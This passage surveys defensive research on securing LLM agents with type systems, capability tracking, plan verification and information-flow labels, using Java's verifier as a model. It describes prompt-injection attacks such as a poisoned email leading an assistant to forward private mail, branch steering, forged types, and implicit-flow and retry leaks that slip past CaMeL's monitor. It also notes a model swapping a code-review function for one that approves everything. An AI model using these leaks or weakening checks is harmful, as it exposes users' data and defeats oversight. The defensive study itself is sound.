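`Trusted Bib` works like the special type that Java's verifier gives to uninitialized objects, except that agent developers can define such types for whatever they care about. But a `Trusted Bib` guarantees only where an entry came from. The agent can still cite a real paper that has nothing to do with the topic, and it will copy any mistake in DBLP.

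Haskell also has a few functions, such as `unsafePerformIO`, that hide an effect from the type. A model that could call them would bypass the scheme. Safe Haskell, a restricted version of the language, excludes them, and a compiler setting can limit the model's code to this version.

ELBA protects files with the same technique. Its functions for reading and writing require a `Path`, a capability that stands for a folder and everything in it and has a hidden constructor. A program that passes a file's location as text does not compile. The developer gives the agent one `Path` to start with, and the agent can narrow it to a subfolder or a single file. ELBA checks at run time, as Java does with array bounds, that a narrowed `Path` still lies inside the original folder. The result depends on the state of the disk, because a link in one folder can lead to another.

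### Capture sets in TACIT

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, chose Scala 3 for their system, TACIT. Scala is not a pure language like Haskell, and an ordinary Scala function can write to a file without any sign of it in its type. TACIT relies on an extension called capture checking, which adds to each type the capabilities that a value can use. Suppose `f` is a capability for a file and `net` is one for the network. Functions that take text and return nothing (`Unit`) can then have these types:

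| Type | Capabilities the function can use |
|---|---|
| `String -> Unit` | none |
| `String ->{f} Unit` | `f` |
| `String ->{f, net} Unit` | `f` and `net` |
| `String => Unit` | any |

The part in braces is the capture set. It is an upper limit, so a function with the set `{f}` may never touch the file. The types are ordered like Java's classes, and where a program needs a function from one row, it can use a function from any row above it. If one branch of a program produces a function with the set `{f}` and another produces one with `{net}`, the set `{f, net}` covers both.

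*Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (Pham, Bračevac and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a compiler blocking a data leak. A program has a capability `fs` for the file system and a capability `net` for the network. Its function `run` accepts only tasks that use nothing except `net`. When the program passes `run` a task that reads a secret file and sends the contents over the network, the compiler infers that the task also uses `fs` and rejects the program. A list of permissions for the whole program would have allowed the task, since the program may use both capabilities.

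TACIT also limits how long a capability lasts. To use files, the agent's code calls a function with this signature:

```
def requestFileSystem[T](root: String)(block: FileSystem^ => T): T
```

The function creates a capability for the folder `root`, passes it to a block of the agent's code, and cancels it when the block ends. The block can return a result of some type `T`, which has to make sense outside the block, where the capability doesn't exist. If an agent tries to keep its access by returning a function that reads a file later, that function has the capability in its capture set, so no valid `T` fits and the compiler rejects the program. The same happens if the agent puts the capability in a list or in a variable outside the block. In one test run, the compiler stopped an agent from returning a list of file handles for this reason. ELBA has no such limit on a `Path`, which an agent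 can return or pass on.

The signature does not limit which folder the agent can ask for, because the folder is ordinary text supplied by the agent's own code. TACIT's functions for using the network and running commands likewise take a list of hosts or commands from the agent. The types ensure that the agent stays within what it asked for, but they do not check whether the request was reasonable. If some folders are off limits, the library's code has to refuse them.

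### Safe mode and forged references

Capture sets are useful only if a program can't falsify them. The counterpart of a forged reference in Java is a type that omits a capability, such as when a function that writes to `f` is given the type of a function that uses nothing. Ordinary Scala allows this through a cast, which tells the compiler to treat a value as having a different type. *Safe Mode*, a page of the Scala reference manual, says that programmers sometimes need such features, but advises against them in agents' code and other code that nobody reviews.

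TACIT therefore compiles everything an agent writes in safe mode, which has six restrictions:

1. The program may not contain casts or pattern matches that the compiler cannot check.
2. It may not use the module `caps.unsafe`.
3. It may not contain `@unchecked` annotations, which switch off some of the compiler's checks.
4. It may not use reflection, which lets a program inspect and call code by name while it runs.
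5. It must compile with capture checking, including the tracking of all changes to stored data, and with "explicit nulls", which means that a value's type shows whether it can be null.
6. It may use global objects and functions only if these are safe themselves.

The bans on casts, unsafe features, annotations and reflection prevent a program from dropping a capability from a type. Capture checking then makes the remaining capabilities visible, and the rule on global objects excludes library functions with effects that the types don't show, such as Scala's ordinary print functions. A library author can mark a module as safe even if it uses forbidden features internally, for example to cache earlier results, but is then responsible for making sure that it is safe.

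Safe mode is stricter than Java's verifier about casts. Java allows a program to cast an object to another class because the machine checks the object's actual class when the cast runs. A capture set exists only during compilation, so the machine can't check it at runtime, and safe mode has to forbid the cast.

With explicit nulls, the compiler also catches the null errors that Java detects only at run time, but it rejects some programs that have no such errors. In one customer-service test, an agent's program used `null` for any reservation it failed to load, then looked for canceled reservations. The compiler rejected the program even though it checked each reservation for null before reading its status and so would have run without a null error.

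Unlike a browser running applets, TACIT receives source code and compiles it itself, so hostile compilers aren't a threat. But its safety depends on the whole Scala compiler being correct, and that compiler is a much larger program than a bytecode verifier.

The compiler features involved are also new. Scala 3.8.3 introduced safe mode as an experimental feature, and Scala's documentation describes capture checking as "highly experimental and unstable". Machine-checked proofs show that the basic type system for capture checking is sound, but Odersky and colleagues write that safe mode itself still needs a soundness argument.

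An error in Scala's standard library shows why this matters. `Try` runs a piece of code and stores either its result or the exception (error) that stopped it. Its signature declared that the stored value kept no capabilities. But reading the value can throw the exception again, which uses the capability that controls exceptions. Pham and colleagues corrected this by sorting capabilities into kinds, so that the type of a `Try` can keep only those that control exceptions and similar jumps. They proved the extended system sound in the proof checker Lean. The extension also lets a function accept code that uses any capabilities except those of a certain kind, which the older system could not express.

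### Code with no effects at all

ELBA and TACIT allow a program some effects, but the system described in *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* (McCann, 2026) allows the checked code none. The code consists of the individual steps of an AI workflow, compiled to WebAssembly, a portable instruction format. A WebAssembly module must list every outside function it calls and has no other way to reach the outside world. When the system loads a module, it rejects the module if any listed function is not on an approved list. It also checks a digital signature to make sure nobody has altered the module since it was certified.

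McCann turned to WebAssembly because an earlier version ran on Erlang's virtual machine, where a program can choose which function to call while it is running. A program's list of imported modules therefore proved little about what it could do. An analysis strict enough to catch everything would have rejected most legitimate programs.

McCann contrasts this check with Java's, which lets verified code use files and the network through the standard library. A WebAssembly module that passes McCann's check has no function for doing either. The check is also simpler than Java's because it only compares two lists. The WebAssembly runtime separately checks the module's instructions.

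A step with no effects can still be useful because it can return "directives", which describe effects to be carried out later. Ten of the approved functions create directives for effects such as web requests, file operations and calls to a language model. After the step finishes, a separate program called the interpreter checks each directive against the permissions in force, carries it out and records it.

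A language model that makes ordinary tool calls already works like this. McCann's system gives workflow code the same single checkpoint but does not make the decision there any easier. McCann acknowledges that a step could put a secret into the address of a web request and still count as pure. The interpreter would have to detect this, just as the application would have to detect a wrong recipient in a `send_email` call.

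The guarantee also depends on the approved functions being harmless. One of the certified modules imports two functions for reading its input, one for returning its output and one for writing to a log. The approved list treats the logging function as pure. Whether it is pure depends on how the developers wrote it, and so far people check this by reading the code.

### What typed interfaces cost

In TACIT, the part of the interface that all agents share is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and writing it requires knowledge of capture checking. Each area of use also needs its own typed functions. For airline and retail customer service, these took a few hundred lines each, about as much as the JSON schemas they replaced. Odersky and colleagues suggest that agents can help write these functions from existing schemas, with a person reviewing the result.

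These interfaces take little work to write, partly because they copy the schemas one for one, but they also inherit some of the schemas' weaknesses. TACIT's email tool takes a list of recipients as plain text, and its banking tool does the same for the recipient of a payment. TACIT protects private data in other ways, notably with a wrapper type called `Classified`, but the types of these two tools are no better than a JSON schema at distinguishing a right recipient from a wrong one.

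A type that does separate them takes more thought. For Michelle's assistant, a developer could follow the example of `Trusted Bib` and create a type `Colleague` with a hidden constructor. Only a function that looks up names in the company directory would return a `Colleague`, and `send_email` would accept no other type of recipient. The attacker's address is plain text from an email, so a program that passed it to `send_email` would not compile. But Michelle could no longer ask her assistant to write to a new client either. The developer could add a function that turns an address into an acceptable recipient once Michelle has approved it, but this would bring back approval requests for new addresses.

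Models also have to write in a language they may not know well. They have little Scala code with capture checking to learn from, and some of their errors have nothing to do with safety. In a Scala string that contains variables, a dollar sign marks the start of a variable name, so a model that writes "$50" in a message to a customer gets an error and has to try again. Retries were a minor problem in the customer-service tests, where at most 8% of programs needed another attempt. McCann's system excludes some languages. Python and JavaScript can be compiled to WebAssembly, but Elixir, which much of the surrounding system is written in, has no such compiler.

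Coding agents fit least well into a typed set of actions, because much of their work is running other programs. TACIT lets an agent run commands from an approved list, but safe mode does not apply to the programs these commands start. Odersky and colleagues therefore recommend allowing only specific, safe commands, and adding a sandbox where security is critical. But to test a change, a coding agent often has to run the project it has just edited, which may include code the agent wrote.

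## Checking a whole plan or each piece as it arrives

The Java verifier receives a whole method, so it can check every path through it before the method runs. An agent's full sequence of actions is seldom available before the task ends, because in ReAct, a common design, the model chooses each call after reading the result of the previous one. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) points out that this loop exposes the model to untrusted web content while it decides what to do next. For example, text in a repository's comments could lead an agent to delete the repository, if the agent's login allows that.

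Developers have found two ways to give a checker something to examine. The model can write its whole plan before reading any data, or it can write code one piece at a time, and the checker examines each piece before it runs.

### Meijer's workflows

Meijer has the model write its plan as a JSON file of named steps. A step gives the tool to call, the arguments, a variable for the result, and the step that comes next. When Michelle asks for a summary of her emails, the middle step of the plan looks like this:

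```
"summarize_emails": {
  "function": { "name": "functions.summarize_emails",
                "arguments": { "emails": "emails_fetched" } },
  "result": "email_summary",
  "next": "return_summary" }
```

The step before it calls `fetch_mail` and stores the result in `emails_fetched`, and the step after it returns `email_summary` to Michelle. The model writes all this before it has seen any mail, so it refers to the emails only by variable name. The attacker's message arrives when `fetch_mail` runs, and by then no model is choosing tool calls.

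Instructions can also reach the model before it writes the plan. The mail tool's description might include a supposed compliance rule that the model must send a summary to an outside address every time it fetches mail. Or a malicious user might ask for a summary and add that every workflow must include a step that sends data elsewhere. The model could then write the leak into the plan. Meijer therefore extends "generate then execute" to "generate, verify, then execute".

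The policy for Michelle's assistant names a source (`fetch_mail`), a sink (the body of `send_email`) and a condition (an outside recipient). A static analysis tool such as CodeQL, which programmers use to search code for security flaws, looks for a path from the source to the sink. The legitimate plan has no sending step, so it passes. The poisoned plan feeds the mail to the summarizer and the summary to `send_email`, so the tool finds a path and the plan never runs.

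Meijer would also like to check that a plan does what the user asked for, which Java's verifier does not do. Suppose a user wants to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, and the model writes a plan that deletes `*.txt` because one call is shorter than two. If the specification requires only that those two files be gone, the plan satisfies it. Someone has to add the condition that all other files stay unchanged so that a program prover such as Dafny can reject the plan. People rarely think to write these conditions because no human assistant would need them.

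According to Zhou and colleagues, Nada Amin and other contributors have since built an open-source version of Meijer's scheme.

### Two models in CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, also starts from a complete program but divides the work between two models. It builds on a pattern that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, in which a privileged model can use tools but never sees untrusted data, and a quarantined model reads that data but has no tools. Odersky and colleagues explain that in CaMeL one model plans, the other extracts information from data, and an interpreter coordinates them.

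Suppose Michelle asks her assistant to send the minutes of last week's meeting to whoever chaired it. The privileged model writes a program that fetches the minutes, uses the quarantined model to extract the chair's address and passes that address to `send_email`. The interpreter then runs the program. If an attacker has added instructions to the minutes, only the quarantined model reads them, and it can only fill in the address.

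It could fill in the wrong one, though. The program would make the same calls in the same order, but the minutes would go to the attacker. CaMeL therefore also tracks the origin of each value and checks it while the program runs. Like Meijer, CaMeL fixes the program in advance, but it leaves much of the checking until run time.

The text of an email can be a harmful value, just as an address can. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) considers an assistant whose quarantined model drafts a reply to an email. The privileged model never reads the draft, but an attacker's text could still get the quarantined model to hide private data in it or include new injections aimed at the user's coworkers.

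CaMeL's programs use a subset of Python in which the model can't define its own functions. Odersky and colleagues argue that it would be hard to lift this restriction and still check programs in advance. A checker would have to work out which functions each variable might hold, and precise versions of this analysis can take exponentially longer as programs grow. TACIT avoids the problem because its types already list the capabilities each function can use.

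### Plans with branches in Soteria

A fixed plan can still respond to what happens during the run. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) represents a plan as a guarded transition system, a set of states connected by transitions. A transition can call a tool, and it may have a guard, a condition on the data collected so far that must hold for the plan to take that transition.

In their example, an airline's policy has two rules for canceling a reservation. The agent must first confirm that the passenger hasn't already flown any of the flights, and it may cancel only within 24 hours of booking. A model writes this plan:

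| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| `LOOKUP` | `Get-Resv` fetches the reservation | `CHECK_AGE` |
| `CHECK_AGE` | `Hours-Diff` computes the hours since booking | `CHECK_RULES` |
| `CHECK_RULES` | none | `DO_CANCEL` if the hours are 24 or fewer, otherwise `NOT_PERMITTED` |
| `DO_CANCEL` | `Cancel-Resv` cancels the reservation | `DONE` |

The plan handles the 24-hour rule correctly but never checks whether the passenger has flown. Soteria finds the mistake before any tool runs, using a method that resembles the Java verifier's. It moves through the states in order and keeps a formula, Σ, that describes everything known about the plan's variables at each state:

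```
Σ(s → s′) = δ( Σ(s) ∧ g )
Σ(s′)     = Σ(t1) ∨ … ∨ Σ(tm)
```

The first line describes a transition from state s to state s′. It takes what was known at s, adds the guard g, and then adds what the action establishes (δ). For a tool call, δ is the tool's postcondition, a declared statement of what is true after the call. The second line joins the formulas of transitions t1 to tm with "or" when they lead to the same state.

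Java's verifier doesn't track which path led to which type, so it rejects a harmless method that stores a number only if a flag is set and reads it back only if that flag is set. A checker that joins formulas with "or" can keep the connection between the flag and the number, so it could accept such a method.

This precision makes it harder to guarantee that a check will finish. Java's verifier always finishes, even on loops, because types can change only a limited number of times, whereas formulas have no such limit. Soteria accepts only plans without loops (though a plan can apply an action to each item in a list), and the prover it uses, Dafny, may still fail to reach an answer.

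Soteria uses the formulas to check three properties. The first is that every tool call meets the tool's precondition, such as a payment being positive. The second is that the plan can't get stuck. At `CHECK_RULES`, for instance, one of the two guards is always true, because the number of hours is either at most 24 or more than 24. The third property is that every path obeys the policy. For this, Soteria adds a log of tool calls to the state it tracks, with the order, arguments and result of each call. The rule about flown flights becomes a formula over this log:

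```
∀ c : Cancel-Resv.  ∃ c′ : No-Flown.
    c′ ≺ c  ∧  c′.rid = c.rid  ∧  c′.r = true
```

The formula requires that before every call c that cancels a reservation, there is a call c′ to the tool `No-Flown` for the same reservation that returned true. On the path to `DONE`, the log contains a cancellation but no call to `No-Flown`, so the formula is false. Soteria rejects the plan and reports to the model which rule the plan breaks. The model can repair the plan by adding a state that calls `No-Flown` and continues only if the call returns true.

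When one plan calls another, Soteria uses only the called plan's contract, which states what that plan needs and guarantees, much as Java's verifier uses only the signature of a called method. A contract can specify much more than a signature can, for instance that the reservation will end up either canceled or unchanged.

A plan can also leave a judgment to a language model. In one example, the plan asks a model to select flights and requires the answer to be a list of one or more flights, each with enough seats. The verifier assumes that the answer will meet this condition. Soteria checks the actual answer when it arrives and halts the plan if the model keeps giving answers that don't meet the condition.

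The proof is about the plan, but a language model carries the plan out and may depart from it. Soteria's strict mode blocks any call that the plan doesn't allow at that point. Its guided mode lets the model choose other calls, and a run-time monitor checks each call against the policy. If a user cancels one reservation and also asks to look up another, strict mode blocks the lookup, while guided mode allows it because reading a reservation breaks no rule. The proof covers what the agent does only in strict mode.

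Conversations weaken the proof further, because the model writes a new plan after each message from the user. Each proof starts with an empty log, so the monitor, which looks at all the calls so far, has to enforce any rule that connects calls in different turns.

### A task that no fixed plan can cover

Michelle's request to do whatever her accountant asks in the latest email shows the limit of fixed plans. A plan with guards can cover requests that the model predicts. It can send last month's invoices if the accountant wants them, and check the calendar if the accountant proposes a meeting. If the accountant asks for a list of Michelle's software subscriptions, no branch fits and the plan has to stop.

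If the model instead wrote a plan with a branch for every tool and took the arguments from the email, whoever wrote the email would be choosing the agent's actions, which the fixed plan was meant to prevent. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) uses a nearly identical example, with a boss instead of an accountant, and calls such tasks "Replan-Needed". It treats them as incompatible with the restrictions that make fixed plans secure.

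Branches also give outsiders some influence over tasks that a fixed plan does cover. If a plan buys an item only when the displayed price is at most $50, whoever controls the web page can determine which branch runs. COBRA, described in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), limits the damage by attaching constraints to each branch before the run starts, then checking values from the screen against the constraints of the branch taken. If the user's request leaves out a value that matters for security, COBRA asks for it before the plan runs, so that a web page can't trigger the question later.

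This limit matters more for some jobs than others. *Securing Web Agents* concludes that fixed plans can support many web tasks, and *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* expects little loss for most uses of an email assistant, since the assistant shouldn't take instructions from incoming mail. Fixed plans suit debugging much less well, because a coding agent can't plan the repair of a failing program before reading the error message, and the first repair often leads to another error.

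### Code that arrives during a run

A Java program doesn't have to be complete when it starts. The virtual machine can load a class in the middle of a run, even one that didn't exist when the program began, and it verifies the class before running its methods. It doesn't need to check the rest of the program again, because the classes already running depend only on the signatures of the methods they call, and the new class has to match those signatures.

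This works because, throughout the run, every value has the type that the code using it requires. The verifier assumes that this invariant holds when a new class starts running, and checks that the class will preserve it. An agent's code could arrive in pieces in the same way if there is an invariant that each piece can rely on and must preserve.

### Recursive agents in ELBA

ELBA's only special function is `agent`. It takes a prompt and a list of functions the model may use, requests a Haskell program of the required type from the model, and runs the program if it has that type. The program can also call `agent`, so the model can receive a result before choosing what to do next.

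For a bibliography on differential privacy, for example, the first program might run one search. If the search finds nothing, the program stops. Otherwise, it fetches the first entry, puts it into a new prompt and calls `agent` again. The model then writes a second program, which might refine the search or add papers to the file.

The second program inherits the restrictions of the first. The new call to `agent` is part of a program of type `BibIO ()`, so Haskell infers that its result must also have this type, which allows only the bibliography library's effects. If the first program gives the second the broader type `IO ()`, the compiler rejects it. The first program can impose a stricter type, such as one that allows no effects.

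Zhou and colleagues prove that these separate checks together guarantee properties of the whole run. They define a trace as the sequence of tool calls with visible effects that a program makes. By their theorem, any property of traces that the language's types enforce for ordinary programs still holds when programs can call `agent`.

The proof replaces each call to `agent` with an ordinary function that queries the model, checks the returned code and evaluates it. This gives a program in the original language with the same type and the same traces, so the language's guarantee applies to it. The model's code may contain further calls to `agent`, so each call has a limit on how deeply others can nest inside it. The proof starts with calls that allow no nesting, then moves to those with higher limits.

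The theorem holds whatever code the model writes, even if an attacker controls the model. A prompt injection in a fetched entry could make the second program fill the bibliography with irrelevant papers, but all of them would come from DBLP.

### Sessions in TACIT

TACIT can run each piece of code separately or keep a session open. In a session, later pieces can use the values and functions that earlier pieces defined, and the compiler checks each new piece against those definitions. Odersky and colleagues give a two-turn example.

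In the first turn, the user asks for a summary of a confidential contract. The agent's code opens the folder, reads the contract and has a trusted local model summarize it. The code stores the result in `summary` as a `Classified` value, a wrapper that hides its contents from the agent. When the code prints `summary`, the user's screen shows the text, but the agent's model receives only `Classified(****)`.

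In the second turn, the user asks how long the summary is. The agent's code can still compute the length of `summary`, but the length is `Classified` too, so again only the user sees it. The capability for the folder has expired, so the code would have to request the folder again.

The types of the stored values connect the two turns, just as the types of objects in memory connect Java classes loaded at different times. An agent's turns are also connected through the model, a connection that Java lacks. The model reads the output of one piece before writing the next, and it can copy anything it has read into the new code as ordinary text, without the type it had before.

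Losing the type of a copied value is sometimes harmless. If a model in ELBA copies a DBLP entry from its prompt into new code, the copy is no longer a `Trusted Bib`, so the program can't add it to the file. Losing a mark that restricts the use of data is harmful, because nothing then limits where the copy can be sent. TACIT therefore prevents the agent's model from reading the contents of `Classified` values. Odersky and colleagues criticize CaMeL because its run-time marks disappear once a value enters the model's conversation.

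### Program holes in LACUNA

In TACIT, a conventional agent loop decides when the model writes the next piece. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, put the model's code inside the program that runs the agent. A developer writes `agent[T](task)` at any point where the program needs a value of type `T`, and leaves the code for it to the model. The call is a hole in the program, which LACUNA fills as follows:

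1. When the developer compiles the program, the compiler records the expected type, the surrounding source code and the variables available at the hole.
2. When the running program reaches the hole, the model receives this information with the task and writes Scala code.
3. LACUNA inserts the code at the hole and runs the same compiler again, with the same settings. If the code fails the check, the compiler's errors go back to the model for another attempt.
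4. If the code passes, the compiler turns it into a class file, which the running program loads and executes.

The last step uses the same kind of dynamic loading as Java programs, except that a language model has just written the class.

LACUNA accepts or rejects each piece as a whole. In one example, the program has a variable `balance` that is 100, and it prompts the model for code that subtracts 50 and returns the new balance as an integer. The model's code subtracts 50 but returns a sentence containing the balance. The compiler rejects the code because a sentence is not an integer, so `balance` stays at 100. A language like Python would have run the subtraction before detecting the mistake.

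The model's code can contain further holes. When the program reaches one, the model is given all the variables introduced so far, whereas an ELBA subagent is given only the text in its prompt and the list of functions it may use. A ReAct loop needs no special support, because each piece of code can call some tools and end with another call to `agent` for the same type, until the model can return the answer directly.

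Nested holes limit the all-or-nothing guarantee. A piece of code might send an email and then reach another hole. If the model can't fill that hole with acceptable code, the program raises an error, but it has already sent the email. Checking in pieces can therefore leave a task half done, which is part of the problem static checking was meant to solve.

Each hole can also have its own permissions, because the model's code can use only the capabilities available at that point in the program. A developer could let the code in one hole read files but not access the network. These restrictions rely on Scala's capture checking and safe mode.

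### Programs that an agent keeps in L3M

An agent in L3M can add to its own tools. If it keeps repeating the same steps, such as searching every file in a project for "TODO" comments, it can write them as a program in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker. When the agent next starts up, the harness (the software that surrounds the model) checks the program and offers it as a new tool. There are three checks:

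1. **Seal.** The file must contain a single expression. The program may not use unsafe features, create its own capabilities (which L3M calls tokens) or assume any axioms beyond Lean's standard three.
2. **Type.** The program must list the kinds of effect it uses, out of eleven that programs can have. If it fetches a web page without listing network effects, it doesn't type-check.
3. **Surface.** The effects on the list must be ones that L3M allows for such programs, and the agent must hold the tokens for them. Otherwise the harness does not offer the tool to the model.

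As part of the first check, the harness has to examine the form of a source file before Lean processes it. Lean can run code from the file while working out its types, so even type-checking a hostile program could do harm. Java's verifier avoids this problem because it only reads bytecode.

When the tool runs, it receives tokens that the agent already held. New tools can save the agent a lot of work, but they can't reach any file or website that the agent couldn't reach before. L3M limits new agents similarly. An agent can start others, and a machine-checked theorem shows that a new agent never starts with more permissions than its parent has at that time.

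*L3M* proves theorems about individual checks, for instance that every function or constant an accepted program names directly is on the permitted list. It argues and tests, but does not prove, that the checks together confine a hostile program, and it has no safety theorem for a whole session. ELBA's theorem covers whole runs, but it assumes that Haskell's compiler and the library work as intended.

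A tool can also match its type and still be useless. In a LACUNA session, the model can replace a function with a new one that has the same name and signature, and later code will use the new version. The model could replace a function that reviews code changes with one that approves everything, and the compiler would accept it.

### Rules about the whole run

Checking some rules requires a complete plan. One of the test policies for Soteria requires an agent that writes a file to read it back and confirm the result. With the whole plan available, Soteria can check that every path to a successful end includes this confirmation. A checker that has only the piece that writes the file can't determine whether a later piece will read it.

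Rules about what must happen first are easier to enforce piece by piece. For example, a special type for approved payments prevents payment without approval, however many pieces the plan arrives in. Types can also partly enforce a rule about reading files back. The developer can require a final result that the program can get only by reading the file, so any run that finishes must have read it. A run that stops halfway may still leave an unchecked file.

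Limits on quantity, such as how many emails an agent may send, fall in between. A checker can count the emails along each path of a complete plan if the number doesn't depend on the data. When code arrives in pieces, each piece might send one email and look harmless, so the system has to keep a count across pieces. Zhou and colleagues suggest extending ELBA with linear types, which can require a program to use a value exactly once, so that one authorization would cover one email.

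*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, based on a literature search in May 2026, found no system with formal guarantees about the safety of agents' plans for whole tasks. Soteria, which came later, offers such a guarantee for the rules in its policy, if it runs in strict mode and the tools follow their contracts.

An agent can also choose its actions step by step while untrusted text is kept away from the model that makes the choices. *L3M* describes a pattern in which an agent sorts bug reports that anyone can write, without reading them itself. A program that the harness has checked fetches each report's page and passes it to a new agent with no access to project files or the network. The program asks this new agent whether the page reports a particular kind of fault, and reduces the reply to "yes", "no" or "unclear".

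An attacker who takes over the second agent can influence only which of the three words comes back. The word carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits per page, as long as the timing and failures of the call reveal nothing more. The first agent can then decide what to do based on the word. The pattern works for questions with a short list of answers, so it wouldn't help with the email from Michelle's accountant, which could ask for anything.

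## Tracking private and untrusted data through a plan

Permissions on individual tools can't prevent the leak of Michelle's mail, because she wants her assistant to both read and send mail. A checker can prevent the leak if it tracks where the text of each outgoing email came from.

Information-flow control gives each piece of data a label, such as "private" or "untrusted", and anything a program computes from the data inherits the label. The approach goes back to a 1976 paper by Dorothy Denning. If labels replace types, the Java verifier's algorithm can track them through a plan before the plan runs.

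### Labels in place of types

Labels usually record secrecy (who may see the data) and trust (who could have influenced it). *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the simplest version, with two levels of each, which gives four labels:

| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| public, trusted | a greeting that Michelle dictates for a client |
| public, untrusted | a web page |
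| private, trusted | Michelle's own notes |
| private, untrusted | her inbox |

The labels are ordered, like Java's classes. Public is below private and trusted is below untrusted, and data with a lower label can go anywhere that data with a higher label can. The least upper bound of two labels has the more restrictive level of each kind, so text based on both a web page and Michelle's notes is private and untrusted.

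Any two of these labels have a least upper bound, which was not true of Java's interfaces. Each label can rise at most twice, so the worklist algorithm ends even if the plan has loops.

Two levels of secrecy can't express that different people may read different private data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes labels that list the permitted readers. If Michelle and Raj may read one email, and Michelle and Lena may read another, only Michelle may read a summary of both, so the least upper bound of the two labels is the intersection of their lists. For trust, a label can list everyone who might have written part of the data, and the least upper bound is the union of the lists.

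### A plan with a branch

The rules and plan below are an invented illustration, not those of a published system. The checker records a label for each variable and one for the context, which reflects the conditions that decide whether the current step runs. The context starts as public and trusted, and so does any text from Michelle's request. Each tool has a transition rule:

| Tool | Conditions | Label of the result |
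|---|---|---|
| `fetch_mail()` | none | private, untrusted |
| `summarize(x)` | none | least upper bound of `x` and the context |
| `send_email(to, body)`, to a colleague | `to` and the context are trusted | no result |
| `send_email(to, body)`, to anyone else | `to` and the context are trusted; `to`, `body` and the context are public | no result |

If the checker can't tell from the plan who the recipient is, it applies the last rule.

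Michelle asks that on Fridays her assistant send her colleague Raj a summary of her mail. On other days, it should send her client Dana the sentence "No news today." The model writes the plan shown in the first two columns. The value `friday` comes from the system clock and is public and trusted, so the context never changes.

| Step | Action | Label of `note` before the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `mail = fetch_mail()` | not set |
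| 2 | if `friday`, go to 3, otherwise to 4 | not set |
| 3 | `note = summarize(mail)`, then go to 5 | not set |
| 4 | `note = "No news today."` | not set |
| 5 | if `friday`, go to 6, otherwise to 7 | private, untrusted |
| 6 | `send_email(raj, note)`, then stop | private, untrusted |
| 7 | `send_email(dana, note)`, then stop | private, untrusted |

After step 1, `mail` is private and untrusted. Step 3 gives `note` the same label, while step 4 makes it public and trusted. The two paths meet at step 5, where the checker gives `note` the least upper bound of the two labels, which is private and untrusted. Step 6 passes because Raj is a colleague. Step 7 has no transition because Dana is outside the company and `note` is not public, so the checker rejects the plan before the agent fetches any mail.

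This is a false rejection, because `note` contains the summary only on Fridays and step 7 runs only on other days. The checker no longer has this information after step 5, just as Java's verifier doesn't keep track of the fact that a register has a value whenever a flag is set. The checker still has to treat `note` as private, because if the model left out the second test and always wrote to Dana, `note` would have the same label before the call, and Dana would receive a summary of Michelle's mail every Friday.

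The model can repair the plan by moving each `send_email` call into the branch that sets its text. The checker then never combines the two labels, so it accepts the plan.

The rules also stop the original attack, whether the attacker's address is in the plan or comes from an email. However, the summary Raj receives may contain text written by outsiders, and the rules don't protect him from it. Requiring a trusted `body` would protect him, but then the assistant couldn't send anyone a summary of incoming mail.

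### Leaks through conditions

Labeling variables isn't enough to catch a program that reveals a secret by acting or not acting. Suppose the assistant sends Dana "Good morning" only if Michelle's inbox mentions a merger. If Dana knows the plan, she can tell from the greeting or its absence whether the inbox mentions one.

To catch this, the checker raises the context inside a branch to the least upper bound of the old context and the condition's label. Here the context becomes private and untrusted, so the checker rejects the call to `send_email`. It would reject the call even if the inbox were public, because anyone who can email Michelle could decide whether Dana gets the message. Variables set inside the branch also take on the context's label. Where the branches meet again, the context returns to its earlier label.

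Researchers had already extended Java's verification in this way. In *A Certified Lightweight Non-Interference Java Bytecode Verifier* (2007), Barthe, Pichardie and Rezk replace the types on the stack with secrecy levels. They give each local variable x a fixed level, level(x), and each instruction i a context level, se(i). Three of their rules, slightly simplified, are:

| Instruction at i | Stack before | Stack after | Condition |
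|---|---|---|---|
| `load x` | S | level(x).S | none |
| `store x` | k.S | S | lub(k, se(i)) ≤ level(x) |
| `ifeq j` | k.S | S | k ≤ se(p) for every p in region(i) |

If a program loads a private variable and stores it in a public one, the `store` has no transition, so the verifier rejects it. The third rule covers conditions. The region of a branching instruction contains the instructions whose execution depends on the branch, up to the point where the paths meet again. For example, a program might set public x to 0 if private y is true and to 1 otherwise. Both numbers are public, but `ifeq` makes the context private at both `store` instructions, so the verifier rejects them.

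A structured plan shows where each branch ends. Bytecode has only jumps, so the program comes with a list of the instructions each branch controls, much as a class file includes a StackMapTable. The information-flow verifier checks this list. The rest works like Java's own verifier, except that each method's signature gives the secrecy levels of its parameters and result.

Exceptions complicate the analysis because any instruction that can fail is also a branch. Barthe and colleagues therefore first run other analyses to rule out exceptions that can't occur. They used the proof assistant Coq to prove that accepted programs satisfy noninterference, which means that if two runs finish and their inputs differ only in private values, their public results are the same. They also extracted a working verifier from the proof. The final journal version of their paper appeared in 2013.

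A monitor that tracks labels only while a program runs can miss such leaks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found one in CaMeL, whose monitor raises a variable's label only on the branch that runs. The trick dates from the 1970s, and a version of it looks like this:

```
tmp = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(attacker, "rich")
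```

If the balance is high, the third line sets `tmp` to false and marks it private. The fourth line then does nothing, so `rich` stays true and keeps its public label, and the email goes out. If the balance is low, `tmp` stays true and public, `rich` becomes false, and no email goes out. In both cases `rich` reveals whether the balance is high, even though its label is public.

A static checker follows both branches. The third line might change `tmp` in a private context, so `tmp` is private from then on. The fourth line makes `rich` private for the same reason, and the checker rejects the last line.

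Garby and colleagues describe another leak through CaMeL's retries. Whether the monitor stops a run can depend on private data, and the loop that starts the next attempt runs outside the monitor. An attacker who can cause many retries could extract a secret one bit at a time. A static check avoids this leak if its verdict depends only on the plan and its labels, not the private data.

### Checking labels before a plan runs

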